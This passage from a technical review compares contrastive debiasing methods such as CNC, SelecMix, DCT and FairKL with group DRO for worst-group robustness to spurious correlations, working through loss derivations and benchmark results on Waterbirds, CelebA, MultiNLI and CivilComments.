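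CNC pairs each anchor with positives that have the other background and negatives that have the same background as the anchor. The last term becomes $u$ instead of $u/17$, and the loss rises as soon as the encoder represents the background. A background-only encoder can do no better than ignore the background, which keeps the loss at 3.53.

*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) describes how the shortcut appears in the trained representation. Positives that share the anchor's background are closest to the anchor, followed by the other positives, the negatives with the same background, and the remaining negatives. Every positive is closer than every negative, so the training loss is low, but the positives and the negatives are each still ordered by background.

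### The sampling ablation

Zhang and colleagues tested CNC's rule by relaxing it in three ways. "Class only" keeps CNC's positives but draws negatives from any other class. "Prediction only" keeps the positives and draws negatives with the same first-stage prediction as the anchor, whatever their class. "Plain supervised" chooses both positives and negatives by class. Standard deviations over three runs are in brackets, and information is in nats.

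| Dataset and sampling | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Class information | Attribute information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CNC | 88.5% (0.3) | 90.9% | 0.356 | 0.002 |
| Waterbirds, prediction only | 86.1% (0.5) | 93.6% | 0.350 | 0.016 |
| Waterbirds, class only | 82.2% (1.0) | 95.6% | 0.359 | 0.160 |
| Waterbirds, plain supervised | 62.3% (2.2) | 96.8% | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CelebA, CNC | 88.8% (0.9) | 89.9% | 0.244 | 0.145 |
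| CelebA, prediction only | 75.0% (5.9) | 88.2% | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| CelebA, class only | 79.2% (0.4) | 89.5% | 0.234 | 0.238 |
| CelebA, plain supervised | 61.5% (2.0) | 90.4% | 0.229 | 0.322 |

On Waterbirds, plain supervised contrastive training is no better than ERM (62.6%). Changing the positives, as in the class-only version, raises accuracy by 20 points, and also requiring the negatives to share the anchor's prediction adds another six. On CelebA, restricting the negatives matters more and adds almost ten points.

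The prediction-only version does well on Waterbirds, which is surprising because most of its negatives belong to the anchor's own class. If the predictions match the backgrounds, 85% of the candidate negatives for a waterbird on water are other waterbirds on water, and 98% of those for a landbird on land are other landbirds on land. Pushing examples of the same class apart should make the classes harder to separate, and on CelebA this version has the lowest class information and an unstable worst-group accuracy.

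The ablation also changes the data for the cross-entropy loss, which CNC computes on the same batches. If all versions use the 68-image layout, a background-only rule would be right on 50% of the images in a CNC batch, just over 70% in the class-only and prediction-only versions, and about 96% in the plain version. Worst-group accuracy falls in the same order. The experiment shows that the sampling rule matters, but not how much of its benefit comes through the contrastive loss. A cleaner test would vary the contrastive pairs and compute cross-entropy on the same balanced images in every version.

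Batch composition may also explain why plain supervised training beats ERM (47.7%) on CelebA, because half the examples in each batch would be blond, compared with 15% of the training set.

### The loss as robust optimisation over negatives

*Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the softmax weights solve a worst-case problem. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the least favourable distribution of the data (here, the negatives) within some distance of the observed one.

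Let $Q_0$ be the distribution that supplies the negatives. The least favourable alternative $Q$ concentrates on negatives similar to the anchor, but pays a price for departing from $Q_0$:

$$\max_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[s] - \tau\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_0)\Big\}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution gives each negative a weight proportional to $Q_0\,e^{s/\tau}$, and the maximum is $\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[e^{s/\tau}]$. Subtracting the positive's similarity $s^+$ and dividing by $\tau$ gives

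$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[e^{s/\tau}]},$$

which is a standard contrastive loss. The temperature is the price of departing from $Q_0$, so a low temperature allows the worst case to be more extreme.

For two equally likely negatives at 0.8 and 0.0, the worst case at $\tau = 0.5$ puts 83% of the weight on the harder one, a divergence of 0.24 nats. At $\tau = 0.1$ it puts 99.97% there, and the divergence is 0.69, practically the maximum for two examples. Wu and colleagues also give an approximation,

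$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{2\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is the allowed divergence and the variance is over the negatives. In this example it gives 0.58 for the first case, close to the true 0.5, but 0.34 for the second, where the true value is 0.1. It is a poor guide at the temperatures CNC uses.

The loss of Khosla and colleagues differs slightly because its denominator also includes the positives. This changes the total force on the negatives but not each negative's share of it, so the worst-case interpretation still describes their relative weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that in practice the worst case is also limited to the negatives in the batch. CNC uses 17 negatives per anchor on Waterbirds.

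The theory predicts two weaknesses. A single outlier that is very similar to the anchor can receive almost all the weight, which slows and destabilises training. The loss can also be too conservative, because the most useful negatives are often among the closest 20% rather than the closest 1%.

Wu and colleagues' experiments are self-supervised, so training uses no class labels. The positive is an altered copy of the anchor, and the negatives are other images, including some from the anchor's class, called false negatives. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the best temperature fell as the share of false negatives rose.

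This seems to conflict with the warning about outliers, which favours a higher temperature. Their explanation is that more false negatives put $Q_0$ further from the ideal distribution, so the loss has to cover a wider range of alternatives. But their supporting bound needs an enormous number of negatives at low temperatures. For cosine similarities, its error term contains $e^{2/\tau}$, which is about 485 million at $\tau = 0.1$, so the bound guarantees nothing for a batch with 17 negatives.

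Tuning the temperature helped more than changing the loss. On STL-10, another image dataset, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 81.1% to 87.9%. Two methods designed to handle false negatives or emphasise hard ones reached 88.2% and 87.5% with tuned temperatures.

Wu and colleagues' own remedy, ADNCE, multiplies each negative's weight by a bell curve centred on a chosen similarity $\mu$ with width $\sigma$. The combined weight is proportional to

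$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau} - \frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which peaks at $s = \mu + \sigma^2/\tau$. With the default $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the peak is ten units above $\mu$, far beyond the maximum cosine similarity of 1, so the closest negatives still get the most weight. With $\mu = 0.5$, the width would have to be below about 0.22 for the weight to fall among the closest negatives. Anyone adding ADNCE to CNC would therefore need to tune $\sigma$ as well.

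### Other ways to use misleading pairs

BiasCon, which Hong and Yang introduced in 2021, uses almost the same positives as CNC. According to Barbano and colleagues, it pulls an anchor towards positives with a different spurious attribute and separates those positives from all negatives. Like the class-only version of CNC, it doesn't select negatives by attribute. Barbano and colleagues object that it leaves out the positives that share the anchor's attribute, which may be why Hong and Yang combine it with cross-entropy.

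Barbano and colleagues propose two changes of their own. Their contrastive loss, ε-SupInfoNCE, compares each positive with the negatives only and leaves the other positives out of the denominator:

$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_i^+}}{e^{s_i^+ - \epsilon} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-}}.$$

The setting $\epsilon$ controls how much closer positives should be than negatives. One argument against including the other positives, as Khosla and colleagues do, is that it forces all positives towards one point, and that a network does this first for the easy positives with the same attribute.

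The other change is a penalty called FairKL. For each anchor, it compares the distances to same-attribute positives with the distances to different-attribute positives. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of the first set divided by that of the second, and let $g$ be the gap between the two means, also divided by the second standard deviation. The penalty is then

$$R = \frac{r^2 + g^2 - 1}{2} - \log r,$$

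which is zero only if both the means and the standard deviations match.

If the means are 0.2 and 0.8 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the penalty is 18. If the means are equal but the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.32. An earlier penalty, EnD, compares only the means, so it would not capture the difference in standard deviations.

Barbano and colleagues tested these methods on Biased-MNIST, where the background colour matches the digit in most training images. The columns give the share of matching images, and the values are accuracy on unbiased test data.

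| Method | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.8% | 79.5% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| Supervised contrastive with margin | 91.1% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 24.4% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 91.2% | 83.7% | 73.9% | 33.2% |
| EnD | 94.8% | 94.0% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| BiasCon with cross-entropy | 97.7% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 15.1% |
| Cross-entropy with FairKL | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 79.9% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE with FairKL | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 90.5% |

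The new contrastive loss differs clearly from the older one only at 99.9%, where both have standard deviations above three points. FairKL makes a much bigger difference and works well even with plain cross-entropy. BiasCon collapses at 99.9% partly because Barbano and colleagues ran it without its usual oversampling of exceptions, so few random batches contained the positives it needs. CNC avoids this problem by building each batch around an anchor.

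Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, use misleading pairs without a contrastive loss on the final model. They train a separate biased model with a contrastive loss that gives extra weight to pairs it already finds similar, so its representation groups images by their easy features. SelecMix then goes through the images in a batch and picks a partner $x_k$ for each image $x_i$. The partner is either the least similar image of the same class or the most similar image of another class. The final model trains on the blend

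$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_k, \qquad \tilde{y} = y_k, \qquad \lambda \le 0.5.$$

The partner usually breaks the spurious correlation. It contributes at least half of the blended image and supplies the whole label.

The next table gives test accuracy when 0.5% of the training images break the correlation. Corrupted CIFAR-10 links each class to a type of image distortion, and BFFHQ is a set of face images in which age is the class and gender is the spurious attribute.

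| Dataset | No mixing | Same-class partners | Other-class partners | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 35.7% | 58.5% | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 23.3% | 37.2% | 35.2% | 38.1% |
| BFFHQ | 56.2% | 66.2% | 70.3% | 71.6% |

Both kinds of pair help, and neither is consistently better. Blending random pairs lowered accuracy on BFFHQ to 52.8%, so it matters which examples are paired.

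FairKL reached 33.3% on the same version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 64.8% on BFFHQ. The ordinary baselines in the two papers are within a point of each other, so SelecMix's lead of five to seven points is probably real. That lead is notable because FairKL needs attribute labels or estimates of them.

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces debiasing contrastive learning (DCT) for language tasks. The main task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, which is called entailment. In the training set, MNLI, pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment". The test set HANS includes pairs that share many words but have no entailment.

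DCT trains a small language model that relies on spurious cues. For each anchor, the positives are the least similar same-class examples from a set that the small model misclassified with high confidence. The hard negative is the example from another class whose representation in the small model is most similar to the anchor's. Because these representations change during training, DCT chooses the hard negative again every epoch. It takes other, ordinary negatives from a queue of stored representations.

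BERT trained with cross-entropy scores 61.2% on HANS. Adding plain supervised contrastive training raises this to 63.2%, and full DCT reaches 68.3%. Dropping DCT's rule for choosing positives lowers its score to 65.9%, and dropping its rule for negatives lowers it to 65.8%, so the two rules contribute about equally. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stays at BERT's 84.2%.

Lyu and colleagues also varied the number of hard negatives, which is a direct test in a supervised second stage.

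| Hard negatives per anchor | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 83.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy on HANS | 65.8% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 68.2% |

One hard negative gives the full benefit, and using 20 does no harm. This may be because the temperature is low, at 0.04. A negative that is closer by 0.1 then gets 12 times the weight, so the nearest one largely determines the result. The experiment varies the number of hard negatives but not whether their labels are correct.

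### Wrongly inferred attributes

CNC's rule fails when the first model gets the attribute wrong. If the model places a landbird on land in the "water" group, that image becomes a negative for waterbirds on water. The two images differ in both bird and background, so the encoder can separate them by background. If CNC's error rate were spread evenly, about half of the negatives for a waterbird on water would have this problem.

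The gradient formula suggests that the loss partly corrects for this. As long as the encoder represents the background, the true landbirds on water are closer to the anchor and get most of the weight. A wrongly chosen positive with the anchor's background is already close, so its share is high and the loss barely pulls it closer. This may be one reason CNC was less affected by noisy attributes than *Just Train Twice*.

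Hwang and colleagues measured how much a poor biased model hurts performance on Corrupted CIFAR-10, this time with 1% exceptions and SelecMix added to Learning from Failure. They replaced their contrastive biased model with the one from Learning from Failure and used that model to choose partners by cosine similarity.

| Source of attribute similarity | Same-class partners | Other-class partners |
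|---|---|---|
| True attribute labels | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Contrastive biased model | 42.9% | 41.8% |
| Learning from Failure's biased model | 40.3% | 33.7% |

With the weaker model, the other-class pairs no longer improved on Learning from Failure alone, which scores 33.5%, while the same-class pairs kept most of their benefit. Hard negatives thus seem to need better attribute estimates than hard positives, at least in SelecMix, which picks only the most similar image in the batch.

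Researchers can detect the problem by applying the sampling rule to validation images with known attributes, then counting how many negatives share the anchor's attribute and how many positives have a different one.

A confidence threshold can make the selection purer. In DCT, an example becomes a candidate positive only if the small model assigns a wrong class at least a certain probability. Raising this threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased HANS accuracy from 66.3% to 68.3%, but at 0.8 accuracy fell to 64.9%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop to the remaining examples being too few and too similar.

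### Mislabelled negatives

If a waterbird on water is mislabeled "landbird", CNC treats it as a landbird on water and uses it as a negative for correctly labeled waterbirds on water. It is harder than any correct negative because it has the same kind of bird and the same background as the anchor.

If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 11 mislabelled images would join the 182 correctly labelled landbirds on water. Each set of 17 negatives would then have a 62% chance of containing at least one mislabelled image.

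Mislabelled negatives cause more trouble as the encoder improves. Suppose the encoder has learned the birds well, so that all 17 positives have a similarity of 0.8 and 16 correct negatives have a similarity of 0.0, but one mislabelled negative also has a similarity of 0.8. At $\tau = 0.1$, the mislabelled negative receives 99.5% of the weight on negatives, so nearly all the remaining repulsion pushes two waterbirds apart. At $\tau = 0.5$, it would receive 24%.

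The average loss hardly reveals this, since in the example it is 2.89, compared with a minimum of 2.83. A better check is to record which negatives have the largest shares late in training and inspect the ones that recur for many anchors. Correcting or removing these images is the simplest remedy, and a higher temperature limits the influence of any that remain.

Self-supervised learning offers a further option. Jang and Wang, in *Difficulty-based Sampling for Debiased Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe an earlier correction that subtracts the expected contribution of false negatives. If a share $\pi$ of the negatives belong to the anchor's class, the corrected average is

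$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{observed}}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big]}{1-\pi}.$$

In the example, the observed average is about 176. Subtracting 1/17 of the positives' value of 2,981 and rescaling gives 1, the value for the correct negatives. But the result is sensitive to $\pi$, and setting it to 7% instead of 5.9% pushes the corrected average below zero. A supervised version would need a lower limit on the corrected average and a good estimate of the label error rate.

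Jang and Wang warn that combining this correction with extra weight on hard negatives can make training unstable. Their method multiplies a negative's term by a factor between 1 and 2, based on a comparison of distances in a biased and a debiased encoder. The cap limits the extra emphasis, but the exponential weighting in the loss remains.

### Minority examples that the network memorises

Because CNC reuses the same 56 waterbirds on land so often, an encoder could lower the loss by memorising these images and moving them towards the other waterbirds, without learning anything about waterbirds on land in general. CNC's high test accuracy shows that the encoder doesn't only memorise, but partial memorisation remains a risk.

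The clearest sign would be that the training positives are close to their anchors while the waterbirds on land in the validation set stay further away. Worst-group validation accuracy would also peak and then decline, which is a reason to keep the best version of the model rather than the last, as CNC does.

Random cropping and similar alterations add some variety. SelecMix adds more by blending an exception with many majority images. The main image in each blend would still come from the same 56 birds, so blending varies their surroundings more than the birds.

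More positives aren't always better. In DCT, raising the number per anchor from 75 to 150 increased HANS accuracy from 66.9% to 68.3%, but accuracy fell to 66.1% with 500. Lyu and colleagues suggest that larger sets include positives with the same spurious cue as the anchor.

### When one feature improves at the cost of another

Robinson and colleagues studied a different risk, which they call feature suppression. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its representations is the same for every value of that feature. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the self-supervised contrastive loss has equally good solutions, some that distinguish a given feature and others that suppress it. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoder has learned everything useful.

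To test this, they trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss were better at recognising colour but worse at recognising shape and texture. Making the task harder, by lowering the temperature or sampling harder negatives, improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

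A second result helps explain the trade-off. If the anchor, its positive and its negatives all have the same value of a feature, that feature doesn't distinguish the positive from the negatives, and every optimal encoder suppresses it. Hard negatives come close to meeting this condition because they have nearly the same values as the anchor on the features the encoder currently relies on.

CNC aims to suppress the background, but the first model's prediction may also depend on real features of the bird. If a long bill makes the first model more likely to predict "waterbird", then long-billed landbirds become negatives and short-billed waterbirds become positives. The second stage would then discourage the use of both bill length and the background.

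CNC shows little sign of this. On Waterbirds, its representation carries almost as much class information as one from plain supervised training (0.356 versus 0.359 nats), and on CelebA it carries more. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds is six points lower, but some drop is likely once the network stops using the background, which alone would give 95% accuracy on that weighted average. Measuring class information also would not reveal the loss of one bird feature if others can replace it. Probes for several known features, along with majority-group accuracy, would be more sensitive.

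Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, changes the representations instead of the images. It moves each negative a distance $\epsilon$ towards the anchor and each positive the same distance away, which changes their similarities to the anchor by $\epsilon$. Training then averages the original and modified losses. For a positive at 0.8 and a single negative at 0.2 with $\tau = 0.1$, setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises the negative's share of the softmax from 0.25% to 1.8% in the modified loss. The encoder therefore still receives a training signal after one feature separates the pair, which encourages it to learn others. Robinson and colleagues report less suppression and better results on ordinary and medical images, all with self-supervised training.

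Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, train several encoders in sequence. After each stage, their method clusters the representations, and the next stage takes an anchor's negatives only from its own cluster. The features that define the cluster no longer help distinguish the anchor from its negatives, so the new encoder has to find others. The final representation joins the outputs of all the encoders to preserve what each one learned. This would be a drawback in a second stage meant to remove the background, because the representation would still contain the background features from the first encoder, and a classifier fitted to the biased training data could use them again.

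## How contrastive training compares with group DRO

CNC estimates which training examples break the spurious correlation. Group DRO gets this information from group labels, so researchers often treat its worst-group accuracy as the target for methods without those labels. Group DRO also changes how much each group's loss counts, while CNC changes the distances between representations.

### The objective and the algorithm

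Sagawa and colleagues minimise the highest average loss of any group in the training set. If $\hat{L}_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss of group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat{L}_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\,\hat{L}_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Group size doesn't appear in the formula, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

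The algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the network. When a batch contains every group, the weight update is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \hat{L}_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\,e^{\eta_q \hat{L}_h}},$$

where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The network then takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss weighted by $q$. The table shows an example with $\eta_q = 0.01$ and equal starting weights. The last column assumes that the losses stay the same for 100 steps.

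| Group | Loss | Weight at start | After one step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 25% | 24.9% | 12.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.60 | 25% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.50 | 25% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.20 | 25% | 24.9% | 14.2% |

A single step hardly changes anything, but after 100 steps the waterbirds on land have about 45 times the weight they have in ERM. In real training, their loss would fall as their weight rose, and the weight would then move to other groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked only the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

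They prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters. After $T$ steps with $m$ groups, the expected distance from the best achievable worst-group loss is at most proportional to $m/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring a logarithmic term. To guarantee the same distance under this bound, the 25 groups of Colored MNIST need about 39 times as many steps as the four groups of Waterbirds. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover any of the experiments below.

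### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training example. All group losses are then close to zero, including the largest, so reweighting the groups makes no difference. The network has nearly minimised both the ERM and group DRO objectives, even if it has only memorised the rare examples.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI (also known as MNLI). In their version of MultiNLI, the spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never", which often appears when the two sentences contradict each other. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

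| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO brings no gain on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The paper's text also reports no improvement in general, but on Waterbirds group DRO beats ERM by 17 points even without extra regularisation.

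A strong weight penalty prevents a perfect fit to the training data, so the network misclassifies some training examples. Under ERM, these errors fall in the smallest groups. Group DRO avoids this, reaching 97.5% worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set, compared with 35.7% for ERM. Early stopping has a similar effect. For the language model BERT on MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty didn't.

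Even the regularised network generalises less well on small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy dropped from training to test by 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and by 1.0 point for the largest, landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a hyperparameter. With $C = 2$, the best value on the validation set, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

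### How much comes from balancing alone

A simpler way to use group labels is to sample every group equally often and train with ERM. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with group DRO, using a wider search over settings than in their other experiments.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
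| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling gives almost nine-tenths of group DRO's gain over ERM. CNC's batches are also balanced, so much of both methods' gain on these datasets may come from balancing. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than ERM because the network concentrated on the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a group's weight once its loss is low.

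For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as the worst-case objective. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Group DRO also works with somewhat inaccurate groups. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Training on the resulting 64 groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

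Group DRO can improve accuracy on minority groups while reducing it on majority groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to already trained networks. On one version of a dataset called Squares, the network misclassified nearly all minority examples before this training. Group DRO corrected about half of them but lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

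### What each method guarantees

A low group DRO loss means the network does well on every labelled group in the training set. This carries over to new data only if the gap between training and test loss is small for every group. CNC's theorem bounds only the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss for its class.

A low worst-group loss doesn't imply a low alignment loss. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, ±3 for the bird and ±5 for the background, and the classifier uses only the first as its score. The loss is then 0.05 on every image. Yet the outputs for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land are 10 units apart, or 1.71 after rescaling to length 1, where the maximum is 2. Reducing this distance would not lower the group DRO loss. This fits the earlier result that a new classifier, fitted to biased data on top of a group DRO encoder, did almost as badly on CelebA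 as one on an ERM encoder.

A low alignment loss implies a low worst-group loss if the average loss of each class is also low and the classifier's weights aren't too large. With unlimited data, an alignment loss of 0.1 and a weight bound of $B = 2$ limit the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss to $2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.1 \approx 0.28$. CNC doesn't guarantee an alignment loss this low, because it trains with inferred groups.

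Once the network fits the training labels, group DRO's gradient disappears, whereas CNC's contrastive loss keeps changing the encoder until the positives are clearly closer to the anchor than the negatives. This may be why CNC worked on Waterbirds with a second-stage weight decay of 0.001, while Sagawa and colleagues used 1.0 for their strongly regularised group DRO. But CNC's second stage also lasts only a few epochs, and stopping early is a form of regularisation.

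### CNC's benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues compared CNC with group DRO and with methods that don't use training group labels. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. Contrastive Input Morphing (CIM) learns to transform images to remove irrelevant features.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 / 20.1 | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
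| Learning from Failure | 0.0 / 25.0 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 58.8 / 92.5 |
| GEORGE | 76.4 / 89.5 | 76.2 / 95.7 | 54.9 / 94.6 | – |
| PGI | 73.5 / 88.5 | 79.5 / 95.5 | 85.3 / 87.3 | – |
| CIM | 0.0 / 36.8 | 77.2 / 95.6 | 83.6 / 90.6 | – |
| EIIL | 72.8 / 90.7 | 77.2 / 96.5 | 81.7 / 85.7 | 67.0 / 90.5 |
| JTT | 74.5 / 90.2 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
| CNC | 77.4 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
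| Group DRO | 78.5 / 90.6 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

CNC's worst-group accuracy is on average 0.9 points below group DRO's. On three of the datasets, the difference is smaller than either method's standard deviation. It is larger only on Waterbirds, where the difference is 1.4 points and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.6. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both methods, that difference is nine of the 642 test images in that group.

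The size of the Waterbirds gap also depends on which group DRO result is used. CNC would be 2.9 points behind the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues report. *SAGE* (2026) lists the same group DRO results as Zhang and colleagues for Waterbirds and CelebA, down to the standard deviations, so its results are probably copied from theirs and don't independently confirm them. Later papers report both higher and much lower values.

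The methods differ more in average accuracy. CNC is four points below group DRO on CelebA and 7.3 points below on CivilComments-WILDS, where the gap amounts to roughly 9,800 more misclassified test comments if every comment counts equally. JTT beats CNC on CivilComments-WILDS by 0.4 points in worst-group accuracy and 9.4 points in average accuracy. CNC's average there is probably low partly because its batches contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which encourages the network to label too many comments toxic.

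It is also unclear how many times Zhang and colleagues ran CNC on this dataset. The table includes a standard deviation and its caption gives three runs, but the appendix mentions only one.

CNC also takes much longer to train than group DRO. On CelebA, CNC's first stage takes 3 hours for 50 epochs. Group DRO should need only slightly longer for the same number of epochs, which is a small fraction of CNC's total training time.

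### The size of the lead over other methods

The abstract of the CNC paper reports an average improvement of 3.6 points, and the introduction reports gains of up to 7.7 points on CelebA. Both figures are improvements over JTT, which had the second-highest average. But on CelebA, PGI does better than JTT and reaches 85.3%, which is 3.5 points below CNC. Compared with the best competitor on each dataset, CNC's average lead is 2.2 points.

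The reported JTT accuracies vary. The 7.7-point gain on CelebA uses a JTT accuracy of 81.1%, but the benchmark table lists 81.5%. For Waterbirds, the table lists 83.8%, but *Just Train Twice* reports 86.7%, and according to the appendix, the JTT results come from that paper. Using 86.7% reduces CNC's lead over JTT on Waterbirds from 4.7 to 1.8 points, and its average lead over the best competitor on each dataset to about 1.5 points.

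### CNC with true attribute labels

CNC and group DRO differ in their training objectives and in the group information they use. Zhang and colleagues gave CNC the true attribute labels to compare the two methods with the same information. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Dataset | CNC, worst-group | Group DRO, worst-group | CNC, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 80.6% (2.8) | 78.5% (4.5) | 92.4% | 90.6% |
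| Waterbirds | 90.1% (0.2) | 89.9% (0.6) | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| CelebA | 89.2% (1.0) | 88.9% (1.3) | 92.6% | 93.9% |

CNC's reported average lead over group DRO is 0.9 points. About four-fifths of this comes from Colored MNIST, where the lead of 2.1 points is smaller than either method's standard deviation. On the two photographic datasets, the average lead is 0.25 points. These results show that CNC can match group DRO when both have group labels, but not that it is better.

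The Colored MNIST comparison may also be unfair to group DRO, because Zhang and colleagues ran it with $C = 0$, which removes the adjustment for small groups. A typical minority group in this dataset has 12 images and a typical majority group has more than 9,000, so the adjustment could matter more here than on Waterbirds.

On CelebA, using true group labels instead of inferred ones barely changed CNC's worst-group accuracy but raised its average accuracy from 89.9% to 92.6%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to group DRO. Errors in the inferred groups therefore seem to lower accuracy mainly on the larger groups.

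### Group DRO on inferred groups

Group DRO can also use groups inferred by a first model. In the benchmark, GEORGE and EIIL do this on CelebA and reach 54.9% and 81.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reaches 88.9%. Dilution could explain much of GEORGE's low score. Blond men might make up as little as 14% of its best-matching cluster. If their loss is 1.5 and the loss of the others in the cluster is 0.1, the cluster's average loss is only 0.30. The cluster then gets little extra weight, and most of that goes to people who aren't in the minority group.

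Theory guarantees little when inferred groups differ from the true ones. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much closer each training example's representation is to its own class average than to the other class's, and split the training set in half by this margin. The half with smaller margins should contain more examples that break the correlation. They bound the worst loss over the two halves and show that the bound extends to the true groups if each true group has nearly the same distribution as one of the halves.

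Waterbirds is far from meeting this condition. Each half contains about 2,400 images, of which at most 56 can be waterbirds on land. The distance between this group and either half is therefore at least 0.97, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For losses between 0 and $C_2$, the bound for the true group can then be higher by almost $C_2$, the largest possible loss. The evidence for the method comes from its experiments, in which its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for methods that had the same access to group labels.

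### When the groups themselves change

Group DRO covers any change in the proportions of the training groups, but even with correct group labels, it assumes that the examples within each group stay similar. Shen and colleagues tested cases where this assumption fails. In their version of CelebA, no blond men wear glasses in the training and validation sets, but all of them do in the test set. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the minority digits by 90 degrees in the validation and test sets. In CivilComments, the toxic comments that mention Black people never mention White people in training, but always do in testing.

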